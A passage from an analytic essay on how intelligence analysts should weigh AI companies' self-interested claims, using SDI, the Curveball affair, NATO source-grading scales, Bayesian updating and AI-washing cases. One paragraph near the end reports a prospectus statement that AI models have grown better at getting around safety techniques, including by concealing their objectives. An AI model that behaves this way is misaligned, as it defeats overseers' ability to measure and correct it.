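Soviet experts were sceptical of SDI early on. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The Soviet government had also cancelled its own laser missile defence project in 1978 after disappointing results. But the defence industry saw SDI as an opportunity, and in July 1985 it won approval for two enormous programmes, one for ground-based missile defence and one for weapons in space. Most of the projects in them were older than SDI.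 The industry also included the Mir space station, probably to secure the station's funding.

After the 1985 decision, engineers on one of the space projects rushed to build a test version of Skif, a laser weapon meant to attack satellites. By early 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government was trying to limit weapons in space by treaty, and officials cancelled the spacecraft's weapon-related experiments. They still launched the spacecraft that May, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. Podvig thinks the failure probably spared Moscow a serious diplomatic setback.

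By then Soviet planners had found cheaper ways to counter the American system. They could shorten the time a missile's engines burned, add decoys, or attack the satellites the system would depend on. One study proposed fitting a large missile with eight second stages, so that the defence would face many targets much sooner. A planning poster that Podvig reproduces compares how such missiles would fare against several American weapons, including the X-ray laser. Soviet planners therefore allowed for Teller's laser, but only in their plans, which cost little. The government approved the main countermeasure programmes in 1987 and never had to deploy the missile modifications.

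Podvig found no evidence that SDI or the Soviet response to it added substantially to the burden on the Soviet economy. He argues that SDI slowed arms control and strengthened the Soviet officials who wanted an arms race. Confidence in the countermeasures then helped Gorbachev to stop insisting on limits to SDI and to negotiate reductions. Some of the new weapons outlasted the dispute, including a gliding warhead that Russia tested again in 2004 in response to a newer American missile defence. Podvig relies heavily on the papers of one official, Kataev, and other records may yet show that Soviet leaders were more frightened than those papers suggest.

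The files also show that Moscow reacted much faster to hardware than to Reagan's speech. On 13 November 1984, the United States carried out its second test of an anti-satellite missile launched from a fighter aircraft. Two weeks later, the Soviet government ordered a similar weapon. It took more than two years to approve its large response to the speech. The Chinese reactions to AlphaGo and Mythos fit this pattern.

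With SDI, as with AI, a technologist's claim could reach the world through a president. Reagan's White House listened to Teller, as Trump's did to Altman before the Stargate launch. Beijing can also ask its own AI companies what is feasible, as Moscow could ask the engineers who had failed to build a laser defence.

Soviet planners did not need to know exactly how good SDI would be, because cheap decoys could confuse a missile defence system even if it worked quite well. Chinese planners may lack this advantage. Chinese firms can repair the software flaws that a model like Mythos might exploit, but nobody has an equally cheap way to counter a rival's general lead in AI.

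### Who wanted a response

In all three cases, an organisation on the side that received the claims gained by treating the rival as stronger than it was. DARPA wanted a computing programme, the Air Force wanted bombers and missiles, and the Soviet defence industry wanted money for projects it had already begun. The evidence is best for DARPA, because Cooper admitted what he had done. For the Soviet industry, Podvig has documents and interviews. For the Air Force, the only evidence is that its high estimates matched its interests, which would also be true if it had made a sincere mistake.

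Accurate doubts did little to stop the spending at first. DARPA's leaders kept their doubts private, and Velikhov's commission could not restrain the Soviet ministries and may have helped them by calling for continued research. Gorbachev's government changed course only once countermeasures and a serious negotiation with Washington gave it alternatives to building.

Some people in AI are already in the same position, such as Lehane at OpenAI and Zhou Hongyi at the Chinese security firm 360. An American official trying to predict China's response to an AI announcement would therefore need to know whether the Chinese government listens to people like Zhou, as well as whether Chinese scientists believe the claim.

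## How do intelligence analysts weigh a source that has something to sell?

American intelligence agencies have written rules for handling sources with something to gain, such as Feigenbaum and Zhou. The 2002 Iraq estimate shows why those rules are needed, because it relied on a man whom almost no American had met and whose story nobody had properly checked.

### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks. The Germans shared his statements with the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent almost 100 reports about them to other American agencies. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described the trucks to the United Nations Security Council.

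After the invasion, investigators found no such laboratories. President George W. Bush appointed a commission under the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb to explain the failure. The Robb-Silberman Commission's *Report to the President* (2005), as quoted by the online chronology 911plus, found that one man's reporting was "the central basis" for the American judgement about Iraq's biological weapons, and that he "later proved to be a fabricator".

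The DIA's human intelligence service never tried to validate Curveball's story. The commission called this "a major failure in operational tradecraft", in a passage that 911plus quotes. The commission reported in a footnote that when the Americans pressed for a meeting, the Germans replied that Curveball disliked Americans and would not speak to them. Well before the October 2002 estimate, there were signs of trouble that suggested he was unstable more than that he was lying, and the analysts discounted them. The commission also blamed the analysts' tendency to believe what fitted their theories.

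Iraqi exiles who wanted an invasion were another interested source. The best-known exile politician was Ahmed Chalabi, whose organisation, the Iraqi National Congress, introduced a defector to the DIA who described mobile laboratories, as Curveball had. The DIA warned other agencies in May 2002 that this defector had invented information, but his claim still went into the October estimate, where it seemed to confirm Curveball's. The commission found that Curveball himself had no connection to the Congress. Power Line's *The media's curveball* (2005), a post on a conservative blog, quotes a Wall Street Journal editorial that said the commission's report had destroyed the "myth" that Chalabi had tricked the United States into war.

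Curveball told The Guardian in 2011 that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein. That motive and his hope of asylum were reasons to check his story, though a man who hated the regime could also have worked in a real weapons laboratory. The Germans refused to let the Americans question him, and the Americans let that stop them from checking.

The commission wrote that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons, in a letter quoted by the Arms Control Association. According to 911plus, it blamed poor collection, serious errors of analysis and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis was assumption. It found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence. Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that the commission had not examined pressure from the White House, so nobody could tell whether its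 remedies addressed the real cause. That gap matters for AI because a president who has already announced a race would also prefer certain answers.

### What the directives require

The commission made more than 70 recommendations. Two directives now contain the main rules on sources. The first, on analytic standards, also contains the probability terms given in the first section. ODNI requires analysis to be objective, timely, independent of politics and based on all relevant information, and it adds nine standards of "tradecraft", or working method.

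When analysts assess a company's claim, they must consider the source's access, expertise, motivation and possible bias, as well as the chance of deliberate deception. They must distinguish the information from their own assumptions and judgements. If an argument depends on one assumption, they should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should also give plausible alternative explanations and name indicators, meaning developments that would change their minds.

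The directive does not support ignoring companies' claims altogether. It says that analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments" to reduce the risk of being wrong, and it asks for particular care over alternatives when an unlikely event would have large effects, as an AI breakthrough in a rival country would.

The second directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, governs citations. When a judgement depends on a source, the analyst must cite that source in a numbered endnote and should use the "most original source" available in a suitable form. An analyst following this rule in March 2025 would have cited Anthropic's filing to the government rather than the news article that made the company's forecast sound firmer.

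Each important source also needs a descriptor, a short account of what makes it more or less credible. Analysts may write their own descriptors for public material. The directive also strongly encourages a summary of the whole set of sources, covering its weaknesses and which sources "are meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". An analyst could use that summary to point out that five articles about an AI model all go back to one blog post.

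The directive counts a tweet as a source and requires agencies to save a copy of anything that might change or disappear. Kevin Weil's deleted post about the Erdős problems shows why this is necessary. But agencies usually have to keep the copy for only a year, and for at most five years when it supports an estimate with a stated time horizon. An agency could therefore delete the record of who made a forecast about 2035 before that year arrives.

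Agencies remove sourcing from products meant for the public, so outsiders cannot see how well analysts follow these rules. The rules are still developing. Federal News Network reports that ODNI issued a separate standard in December 2024 for citing public and commercial information, including AI-powered services. An undated notice on ODNI's *Policies* page says the intelligence agencies' policies are under review.

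Analysts can follow the rules of tradecraft and still reach the wrong answer. For example, an analyst could describe Curveball's motives accurately and still believe his false claims. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, treats good tradecraft and accuracy as separate tests and finds neither perfect.

### Letters for sources, numbers for information

NATO uses an older and simpler system, which the British Admiralty's intelligence division developed during the Second World War. An officer gives each report a letter and a number. The letter rates the reliability of the source, based on how often it has been right before. The number rates the credibility of the information, or how likely it is to be true given everything else known. The officer is supposed to judge the two separately.

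For *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course what the grades meant. The table gives the average chance they gave that a report was true when they knew only its letter or only its number.

| Letter | Source | Chance true | Number | Information | Chance true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
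| A | Completely reliable | 86% | 1 | Confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B | Usually reliable | 73% | 2 | Probably true | 79% |
| C | Fairly reliable | 57% | 3 | Possibly true | 61% |
| D | Not usually reliable | 36% | 4 | Doubtfully true | 38% |
| E | Unreliable | 18% | 5 | Improbable | 21% |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | – | 6 | Truth cannot be judged | – |

The averages look sensible, but individual captains differed widely. "Possibly true" meant a 40% chance to one and 80% to another, while "doubtfully true" ranged from 15% to 65%. Each captain gave much the same answers two weeks later, and they largely agreed on which combined grades were better. So readers can use the grades to rank reports fairly well, but they can't tell from a grade what probability its writer had in mind.

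Officers also struggle to judge a source's reliability, graded by letter, separately from the information's credibility, graded by number. Samet describes an Army field exercise from the 1960s in which fewer than half of the reports were graded, and 74% of those were graded B2. Another 13% had another matching pair, such as A1 or C3. In Samet's own experiment, about three-quarters of the captains assumed that a good letter implied a good number. If analysts grade AI claims in the same way, they will give a famous laboratory's forecasts a good number because its science earned it a good letter.

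When the grades conflicted, the captains gave more weight to the number than to the letter. On average they put a 75% chance on a report graded E1, from an unreliable source but confirmed by others, and only 38% on one graded A5, from a reliable source but judged improbable. This is reasonable if the confirmation is independent. But an analyst who counts circular reporting as confirmation can give one executive's boast a grade of 1.

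A more recent experiment showed similar grades to 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts. They rated E1 above A5 when judging how accurate the information was, but below it when judging how trustworthy the information was. An official who asks "Can we trust this?" about an AI announcement may therefore get an opinion of the company, and is more likely to get an opinion of the claim by asking "Is this true?" A sample of 175 members of the public answered in much the same way, so professional training seems to have made little difference.

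The number scale is also poorly suited to fast-moving technology. Older NATO guidance reserved a 5 for information that contradicts earlier reports or departs markedly from an established pattern, and a 6 for information too new to compare with anything. A report of a real breakthrough fits both descriptions. In early 2025, most mathematicians would have given a 5 to a report that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis within two years.

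Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that such scales "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity". They would replace rigid all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines suited to the context. The experiments support their criticism of the scales well, but are weaker support for their proposed replacement, because neither Samet's experiment nor the recent one compared the scales with such guidelines. The participants also had much less information than an analyst has at work. Samet's captains had only a one-line report of a coming attack, and the Canadian and British analysts had grades with no report.

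### Does a structured technique help?

Intelligence agencies also teach structured techniques, set procedures meant to stop analysts from settling on a favourite answer. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised. The analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

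For an AI announcement, the explanations might be that the model can do what the company says, that it can do so only with a lot of human help, or that it can't. A confident press release is consistent with all three, so its entry in the grid does little to help the analyst choose among them. A failed outside test would be evidence against the first.

Controlled tests of the technique have been disappointing. In 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues reported that it made people favour their initial view of what caused an explosion on an American battleship less, but only if they had no professional experience of analysis. In 2018, Mandel and two colleagues compared British analysts who had just learned the technique with others from the same intake who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate.

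Simple arithmetic helped much more. Mandel's team adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the error by 61%. The task used invented tribes and exact statistics, so it could not test whether the grid helps analysts think of an explanation they would have missed, which may be its main use in real work. Averaging helps less when the analysts have all read the same company's announcement.

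### Taking an announcement apart

The directives and the Iraq failure suggest a procedure for assessing AI claims, which an invented example can illustrate. Tessaly, an American company, announces that Loom, a model it has not released, "designs chips like an expert". The company reports that Loom scored 84% on a public benchmark of chip design and that a customer now designs chips in half the time. It also predicts that Loom will design a complete processor without human help within 18 months. A dozen news outlets carry the story, and a senator quotes it in a speech. An analyst abroad has to decide what this means for an estimate of the American chip industry.

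The analyst first works out exactly what Tessaly has claimed. "Like an expert" is too vague to be proved wrong, so the analyst can set it aside. The score, the customer's saving and the prediction are separate claims, and each needs enough detail to be checked, such as the number of attempts behind the score or what counts as human help.

Analysts next consider the source's access to the facts behind each claim. Tessaly's engineers ran the benchmark and saw the results, but they know about the design time only from the customer. Nobody knows what will happen in the next 18 months, though Tessaly's staff may have unpublished results that bear on it. Analysts also consider the speaker's job, because a chief executive may be repeating a summary of a summary.

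The analyst then asks who the announcement was for and what Tessaly gains if they believe it. Tessaly is raising money that month, so the audience is probably investors, and all three claims make the company more attractive to them. The analyst should also look for what the company has told people it would rather not impress, such as a regulator considering limits on powerful models. For example, Anthropic's account of Mythos in June, when it wanted the government to lift its ban, was a useful check on what it had said in April.

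The dozen articles and the speech all trace back to one post on Tessaly's website, so the analyst counts them as a single source. The analyst also saves the post in case Tessaly edits it. Tracing a claim can also reveal that it has no origin, as one American official found with Altman's claim about a Chinese project.

An analyst may learn the most from a statement the company would have preferred to leave out. Tessaly's technical report says in a footnote that engineers corrected a third of Loom's designs before they worked. This makes the product less attractive to customers, so Tessaly had little reason to invent it. But an apparent admission can also serve the speaker's interests, as when Lehane told Washington that America's lead was narrowing. The analyst therefore has to check each admission against what the company wants at the time.

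Finally, the analyst looks for evidence that Tessaly doesn't control. No single kind of evidence is decisive, and some of it comes from people who have their own stake in AI's success.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | How much training and use the company can afford | Chips can sit idle, and their sellers gain from talk of high demand |
| Power use | Whether a data centre is really running | It does not show what the computers are doing |
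| Hiring | Which work still needs people | A company can advertise jobs it never fills |
| Customer behaviour | Whether buyers keep paying after a trial | A customer may own shares or receive a discount |
| Outside tests | What the model did under stated conditions | The tester may have an older version or too small a budget |

Tessaly's chips and electricity show that it is a serious company but have almost no bearing on whether Loom can design a processor. Its recent hiring of 60 engineers to check chip designs is more informative. The customer has renewed its contract, but it owns shares in Tessaly. A government laboratory with access to Loom ran the benchmark and got 79%.

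| Claim | Grade | Reason for the letter | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% on the benchmark | B2 | Outsiders have usually reproduced Tessaly's scores | The laboratory's result was close but lower |
| Customer halved its design time | F3 | Tessaly has not published such figures before | The customer renewed, but it owns shares |
| Complete processor in 18 months | D4 | Tessaly has met one of its five earlier deadlines | Loom's designs need many corrections, and Tessaly is hiring people to make them |

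On average, Samet's captains would have given a B2 report an 81% chance of being true and a D4 report a 32% chance. Because the captains disagreed so much with one another, the analyst should state a probability in words from the American scale and not leave readers to infer it from the grade. The estimate might say that Loom very likely scores about 80% on the benchmark but is unlikely to design a complete processor unaided within 18 months. A separate sentence would explain that confidence in the second judgement is low because it is based on a short record of deadlines and a footnote.

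"Unlikely" on that scale means 20–45%, which is too high to ignore if the result would transform the chip industry, so the analyst should tell policymakers what to watch for. A working processor from a factory would be strong evidence for Tessaly's claim, and so would a decision to stop hiring people to check Loom's designs.

### Why one letter is not enough

The officer who assigns a letter is supposed to consider how often the source has been right. A company's accuracy depends heavily on what it is talking about. Suppose Tessaly has published 20 benchmark scores, of which outsiders reproduced 18, and set ten deadlines (including the five chip deadlines in the example), of which it met two. Its overall record is 20 out of 30, or 67%, which falls between Samet's averages for B and C. An analyst who applied that figure to everything would be too sceptical of the next score, which deserves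 about 90% confidence, and much too trusting of the next deadline, which deserves about 20%.

A company can also improve a single-letter reliability rating without getting better at forecasting. If Tessaly published 50 more accurate scores, its overall record would rise to 70 out of 80, even though it had missed eight deadlines out of ten. That 88% record would be slightly above what the captains expected of a completely reliable source.

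Real companies' claims also vary in reliability. Anthropic's published figure for AI's share of its code was more careful than what Amodei and Cherny said in conversation, so a company's statements on the same subject may need different letter grades for reliability depending on whether they come from a formal report or an interview. OpenAI's proofs that come with Lean certificates hardly need a grade, because anyone can check them.

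Separate grades each rest on fewer cases. Meeting two deadlines out of ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. Deadlines for different products may also have little in common, and a company that replaces its chief executive may start to forecast differently. An analyst who splits the record too finely will end up grading everything F, which means that reliability cannot be judged.

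The American directive lets analysts describe a public source in their own words, which avoids the problem. In a one-sentence descriptor for Tessaly, an analyst could write that outsiders usually reproduce its scores, that it has missed most of its deadlines, and that it was raising money when it made the announcement. A reader who disagrees with the analyst's conclusion could then see which part to dispute.

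## How far should an interested claim move an estimate?

Readers can learn from a one-sentence descriptor why to be wary of Tessaly, the invented chip-design company, but not how much its next announcement should change an estimate. To work that out, an analyst needs a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The analyst multiplies the odds of the hypothesis before the evidence by this ratio to get the odds after it.

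Suppose Tessaly announces that Loom can now approve a finished chip design with no engineer checking it. Before the announcement, an analyst put the chance that Loom could do this at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The analyst thinks Tessaly would announce the ability with probability 0.9 if Loom had it. But Tessaly is raising money and outsiders can't use Loom, so the analyst thinks Tessaly would make the same announcement with probability 0.6 if Loom didn't have it. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. Multiplying the earlier odds by 1.5 gives odds of 1 to 6, or a probability of about 14%.

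Five news outlets then report the announcement. This is circular reporting, so the five reports add no evidence beyond the announcement. An analyst who treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times and reaches about 46%. On the American scale, that moves the estimate from "very unlikely" to "roughly even chance".

Suppose a government laboratory then gives Loom a test that the model would pass with probability 0.9 if it had the ability and 0.1 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 9, so a pass correctly moves the estimate from 14% to 60%. An analyst who had started from the mistaken 46% would go to 88%.

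The answer depends heavily on the figure of 0.6. Executives' track records are too short to calculate it from, so an analyst has to choose a value by judgement and see how much the answer changes with others.

| Chance that Tessaly would make the claim if it were false | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 50% |
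| 0.02 | 45 | 83% |

Tessaly's announcement carries no information, however confident it sounds, if Tessaly would make it whether or not it was true, but it is stronger evidence than the laboratory's test if Tessaly would almost never make it falsely.

A company's silence is also evidence. With the original figures, Tessaly would stay quiet with probability 0.1 if Loom had the ability and 0.4 if it didn't, so silence would reduce the estimate from 10% to under 3%. This inference holds only when a company has every reason to boast. One that feared export controls might keep quiet about a real advance.

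### Why talk is cheap

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it carries no direct penalty for the speaker, whether it is true or false. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) use the example of a job applicant to show when such statements are informative. The employer can believe what she says about her ability if she would be miserable in a job beyond it, because she then has no reason to lie. But if she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

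Most speakers are somewhere in between. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker who wants to exaggerate can't credibly report an exact figure, but can credibly report which of several broad ranges the figure falls in. The closer the two sides' interests, the more the listener can learn.

For example, suppose a model's ability could be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and its maker wants analysts to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. If analysts subtract 10 from whatever the company says, the company will add 20. But the company can credibly say "low" or "high" if everyone understands "low" to mean below 30. Analysts who hear "low" will guess 15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "high" will guess 65. A company whose model is at 20 wants analysts to believe 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it does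 best by truthfully saying "low". If its model is at 40, it wants them to believe 50, which is closer to 65, so it truthfully says "high".

A company that wanted to exaggerate by only 5 points could use three ranges, while one that wanted to exaggerate by 25 or more could convey nothing. The "low" range covers 30 points and the "high" range covers 70, so analysts learn more from an admission of weakness than from a boast.

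In practice, analysts don't know how far a company would like to mislead them, and executives are less calculating than the model assumes. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. They consider it absurd to treat cheap talk as noise when the speaker has no reason to lie, although doing so is always logically consistent. They write that people normally start from the literal meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

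### Investors and foreign governments hear the same statement

An AI company's public claims reach investors and foreign governments at once. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models this kind of problem with a speaker who adds up what it would gain or lose with each audience. One of the paper's examples is a firm whose statements reach both the capital market and a rival that might enter its business.

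Suppose Tessaly gains 5, in some unit of money, if its investors know the truth about Loom, because misled investors won't pay for the next model. It would gain 3 by misleading a foreign government, whose alarm would help Tessaly win contracts at home. Tessaly would lie to that government in private. In public it has to tell both audiences the same thing, and a lie would cost it 2 overall, so it tells the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this "one-sided discipline". If misleading the foreign government were worth 8, Tessaly would lie in public and investors couldn't believe it either, a case Farrell and Gibbons call "subversion".

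Most AI companies probably care little what foreign intelligence services think of them, so their public claims are about as credible to a foreign analyst as investors' scrutiny makes them. If investors reward a bold announcement without checking it, having them in the audience doesn't make the announcement more credible.

A speaker can also have reasons to exaggerate to one audience and understate to another. A firm that wants a high credit rating but low wage demands would exaggerate its profits to the rating agency and understate them to the union. When both are listening, it may do best to be honest. Anthropic had a similar conflict over Mythos in 2026, and a statement addressed to investors and officials together would have been more credible than what it said in April or June.

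A speaker may also prefer to stay vague with both audiences. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss with two candidates for one promotion, each of whom will stay as long as she has a reasonable hope of getting it. The boss keeps both by refusing to say who is ahead. A company that leaves "AGI" undefined could benefit in the same way if investors are hopeful enough to buy shares and regulators are too unsure to act.

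Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* reports a laboratory game in which adding a second audience changed what the speaker communicated to the first. The players had far less at stake than an AI company does.

### Liability, contracts and reputation

Company claims are rarely pure cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and, at the other, communication in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. The more a company would lose by lying, the less often it will lie, and the further its claim should move an estimate.

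A claim is a costly signal when a speaker would lose more than they gained by making it falsely. Patell and Guest question whether promises by states not to misuse powerful AI can meet this condition, since a penalty that looks large today might be trivial compared with what AI could later bring. The same comparison applies to a company that expects a false claim to bring in millions.

American law can penalize companies for false claims about AI. The financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has brought several cases over "AI washing", its term for false claims about using AI. In March 2024, it announced settlements with two investment advisers (SEC, 2024). Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, was indicted in April 2025 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). In August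 2026, the SEC reached a settlement with GenesisAI, a start-up that planned a marketplace for AI products (SEC, *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili*, 2026). *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, also includes the advertising company Kubient.

| Company and year of charges | Claim | What the authorities found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
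| Delphia, 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would "make it big" | It did not have the AI it described | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Kubient, 2024 | Its AI prevented far more advertising fraud than competing products | It had no actual data to support this | Former chief executive sentenced to a year and a day in prison in a related accounting-fraud case |
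| Nate, 2025 | Its AI bought goods online "without human intervention" | Its automation rate was "effectively zero", and workers in the Philippines placed the orders | Founder pleaded not guilty; each of two charges carries up to 20 years in prison |
| GenesisAI, 2026 | It had up to 25 "partnerships" and would earn as much as $250 million by 2024 | The partnerships were unenforceable and the projections had no reasonable basis | Founder to pay a $50,000 penalty and return about $59,000, including interest |

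Delphia, Global Predictions, GenesisAI and its founder settled without admitting the allegations. Quinn Emanuel also lists an April 2026 indictment of officers at a company that claimed to sell AI-driven automation, but they are accused of lying about the company's finances.

The fines are small. GenesisAI raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people, and its founder agreed to pay about 2% of that. A fraudster who expected to pay no more than that would go ahead even knowing they would be caught. Prison is a stronger deterrent, because an executive can't use the proceeds to offset a prison sentence.

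None of these companies was a frontier developer, and most of the claims were about products they already offered, so the cases are weak evidence of how a court would treat an exaggerated claim from OpenAI or Google. The law firm Quinn Emanuel advises companies to take particular care with "concrete, verifiable metrics". *Consequences Clear for Firms that are AI Washing*, an article by another law firm, Labaton, reports that courts have let investors' lawsuits proceed over specific, checkable statements. A chief executive who says that AGI is near takes much less legal risk than one who states an automation rate, so analysts should usually give the automation rate more weight.

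Liability doesn't guarantee that a particular claim is true, and prosecution can take years. Nate's founder began raising money on his claims in 2019, and prosecutors charged him six years later. A foreign analyst who had believed those claims in 2021 because American law punishes fraud would have been wrong.

Bad publicity hurt Nate much sooner. According to Nisli (2026), a news report exposed its claims in June 2022, the company failed to complete its next funding round, and it dissolved in January 2023. But a false claim can damage a reputation only if someone can show that it is false. It was possible to check whether Nate's app bought shoes by itself, whereas an executive whose AGI forecast fails can dispute the definition of AGI.

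A contract can make a false claim cost a company money before anyone exposes it. If Tessaly promises to refund a customer whenever Loom approves a faulty chip, a false claim about Loom will cost it money with every failure. The terms of a deal therefore matter more than its announcement. As the SEC (2026) set out in its complaint, GenesisAI's "partnerships" were non-binding memoranda of understanding, which cost the company almost nothing to sign.

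### What Anthropic told people who could sue

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus, which describes its business and the risks. Investors who buy the shares can sue over a material false statement in the final version, even if the company made an honest mistake. A company is therefore likely to be more careful in a prospectus than in an interview.

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft of its prospectus in June 2026 (NPR, *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*) and published the prospectus on 26 October. Nolan (2026) quotes it at length in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, so it can be compared with what the company's leaders have said elsewhere.

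| Subject | Anthropic's leaders | The prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Amodei put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25% | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Code written by AI | "Absolutely true" that it had reached 90% (Amodei); "pretty much 100%" (Cherny) | Models write "a large and growing share of our code" |
| AI doing AI research | A chance of over 60% that AI fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 (Clark) | Models "increasingly perform our research" |

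In each case, the prospectus passage is vaguer than the public remark. An analyst who wants to know how much of Anthropic's code AI writes would learn more from the company's published figure of over 80%. The prospectus is better evidence that the trend is real and that the company's lawyers were willing to defend that claim.

Commentators disagreed about the tone of Anthropic's S-1. Nolan called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Both descriptions are fair, because most companies don't mention human extinction at all, and Amodei had spoken about it far more bluntly than the filing did.

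The length of the risk section in Anthropic's prospectus is poor evidence of what the company believes. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares its 69,800 words with the 15,600 in Meta's. A company can lose a lawsuit over a risk it left out but seldom over one it included, so lawyers add every danger they can think of. A company therefore risks little by exaggerating warnings in a prospectus, just as it risks little by exaggerating promises in an interview.

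A few statements deserve more weight. Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. This statement is more credible because it describes something that has already happened and could put off customers and regulators. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's business plan as depending on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to rivals if it doesn't manage this. Foreign analysts can treat this as good evidence of what Anthropic is trying to do, but not that it will succeed.

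Anthropic's spending commitments are also evidence that its leaders believe their forecasts, though they could still be wrong. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. A company that privately expected AI progress to stall would risk ruin by signing such contracts.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and that the preliminary version may change. False claims do get into official documents. Delphia made some of its false statements in SEC filings, and Kubient made one about fraud prevention in its share offering documents.

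### DeepSeek and the cost of believing nothing

Analysts who discount everything AI companies say, as they may after seeing enough cases like Nate, lose executives' inside knowledge as well as their exaggerations. If the discount is a fixed amount, companies that exaggerate can inflate their claims further to offset it, as in Crawford and Sobel's theory, so it hurts only the honest ones. If an analyst instead gives every claim a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a claim that deserves a ratio of 9 will move a 10% estimate to 14% instead of 50%.

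In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how easily outsiders can underestimate a rival. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said its models had surprised them. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* argues that the signs had been there since 2023, when Chinese media began publishing glowing profiles of the company that described its pursuit of AGI and its large new office. The American research firm SemiAnalysis had also written about its abilities.

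The glowing profiles of DeepSeek were weak evidence, but enough to justify finding out more. Sceptical analysts learn to ignore such profiles, and much of what similar ones say about other start-ups is surely wrong. As Wohlstetter warned about Pearl Harbor, the right signs are much easier to pick out afterwards. Some Pentagon staff had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024, so the failure may have been in paying attention or in passing on a warning. Nobody outside the agencies can say whether an analyst saw DeepSeek's claims and dismissed them.

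OpenAI's forecast of its own lead was fairly accurate. The Washington Times (2025) reports that before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it told senior American officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, caught up five months later. Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with the military and intelligence agencies, said the company had expected an American lab to catch up first. She gave this account after the event, so it is weaker evidence than a dated memo. If it is right, an official who dismissed the forecast as a sales pitch would have lost a good estimate of the timing, but accepting everything OpenAI assumed would have led the official to watch American labs instead of Chinese ones.

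### When one error costs more than the other

Missing a real breakthrough may do far more harm than preparing for a false one. That is a good reason to prepare even when a breakthrough is unlikely, but not a reason to raise the estimated probability.

Suppose a foreign government is considering three responses to Tessaly's announcement. Each would waste money if Loom lacks the ability and bring a net benefit if Loom has it. A response is worth making when the probability that Loom has the ability exceeds the waste divided by the sum of the waste and the benefit.

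| Response | Waste if the claim is false | Net benefit if it is true | Worth making above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more intelligence on Loom | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Pay domestic chip firms to try similar tools | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Launch a crash programme | 40 | 60 | 40% |

At 14%, the claim is probably false, but the government should still collect intelligence and pay for the trials. It should not launch the crash programme. The analyst who counted five news reports as independent would put the probability at 46% and recommend the crash programme as well. If Loom passed the laboratory's test, the correct estimate would rise to 60% and the crash programme would be justified.

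Issuing a warning is also a decision, and usually one with little downside. An analyst can properly warn ministers about a 14% chance when the consequences would be serious, as long as the warning includes that figure. The official deciding on the trials and the one deciding on the crash programme read the same estimate, so an analyst who wrote 45% for fear that ministers would ignore 14% would mislead the second official into an expensive mistake. Ministers may also add their own safety margin, not knowing that the analyst has already added one.

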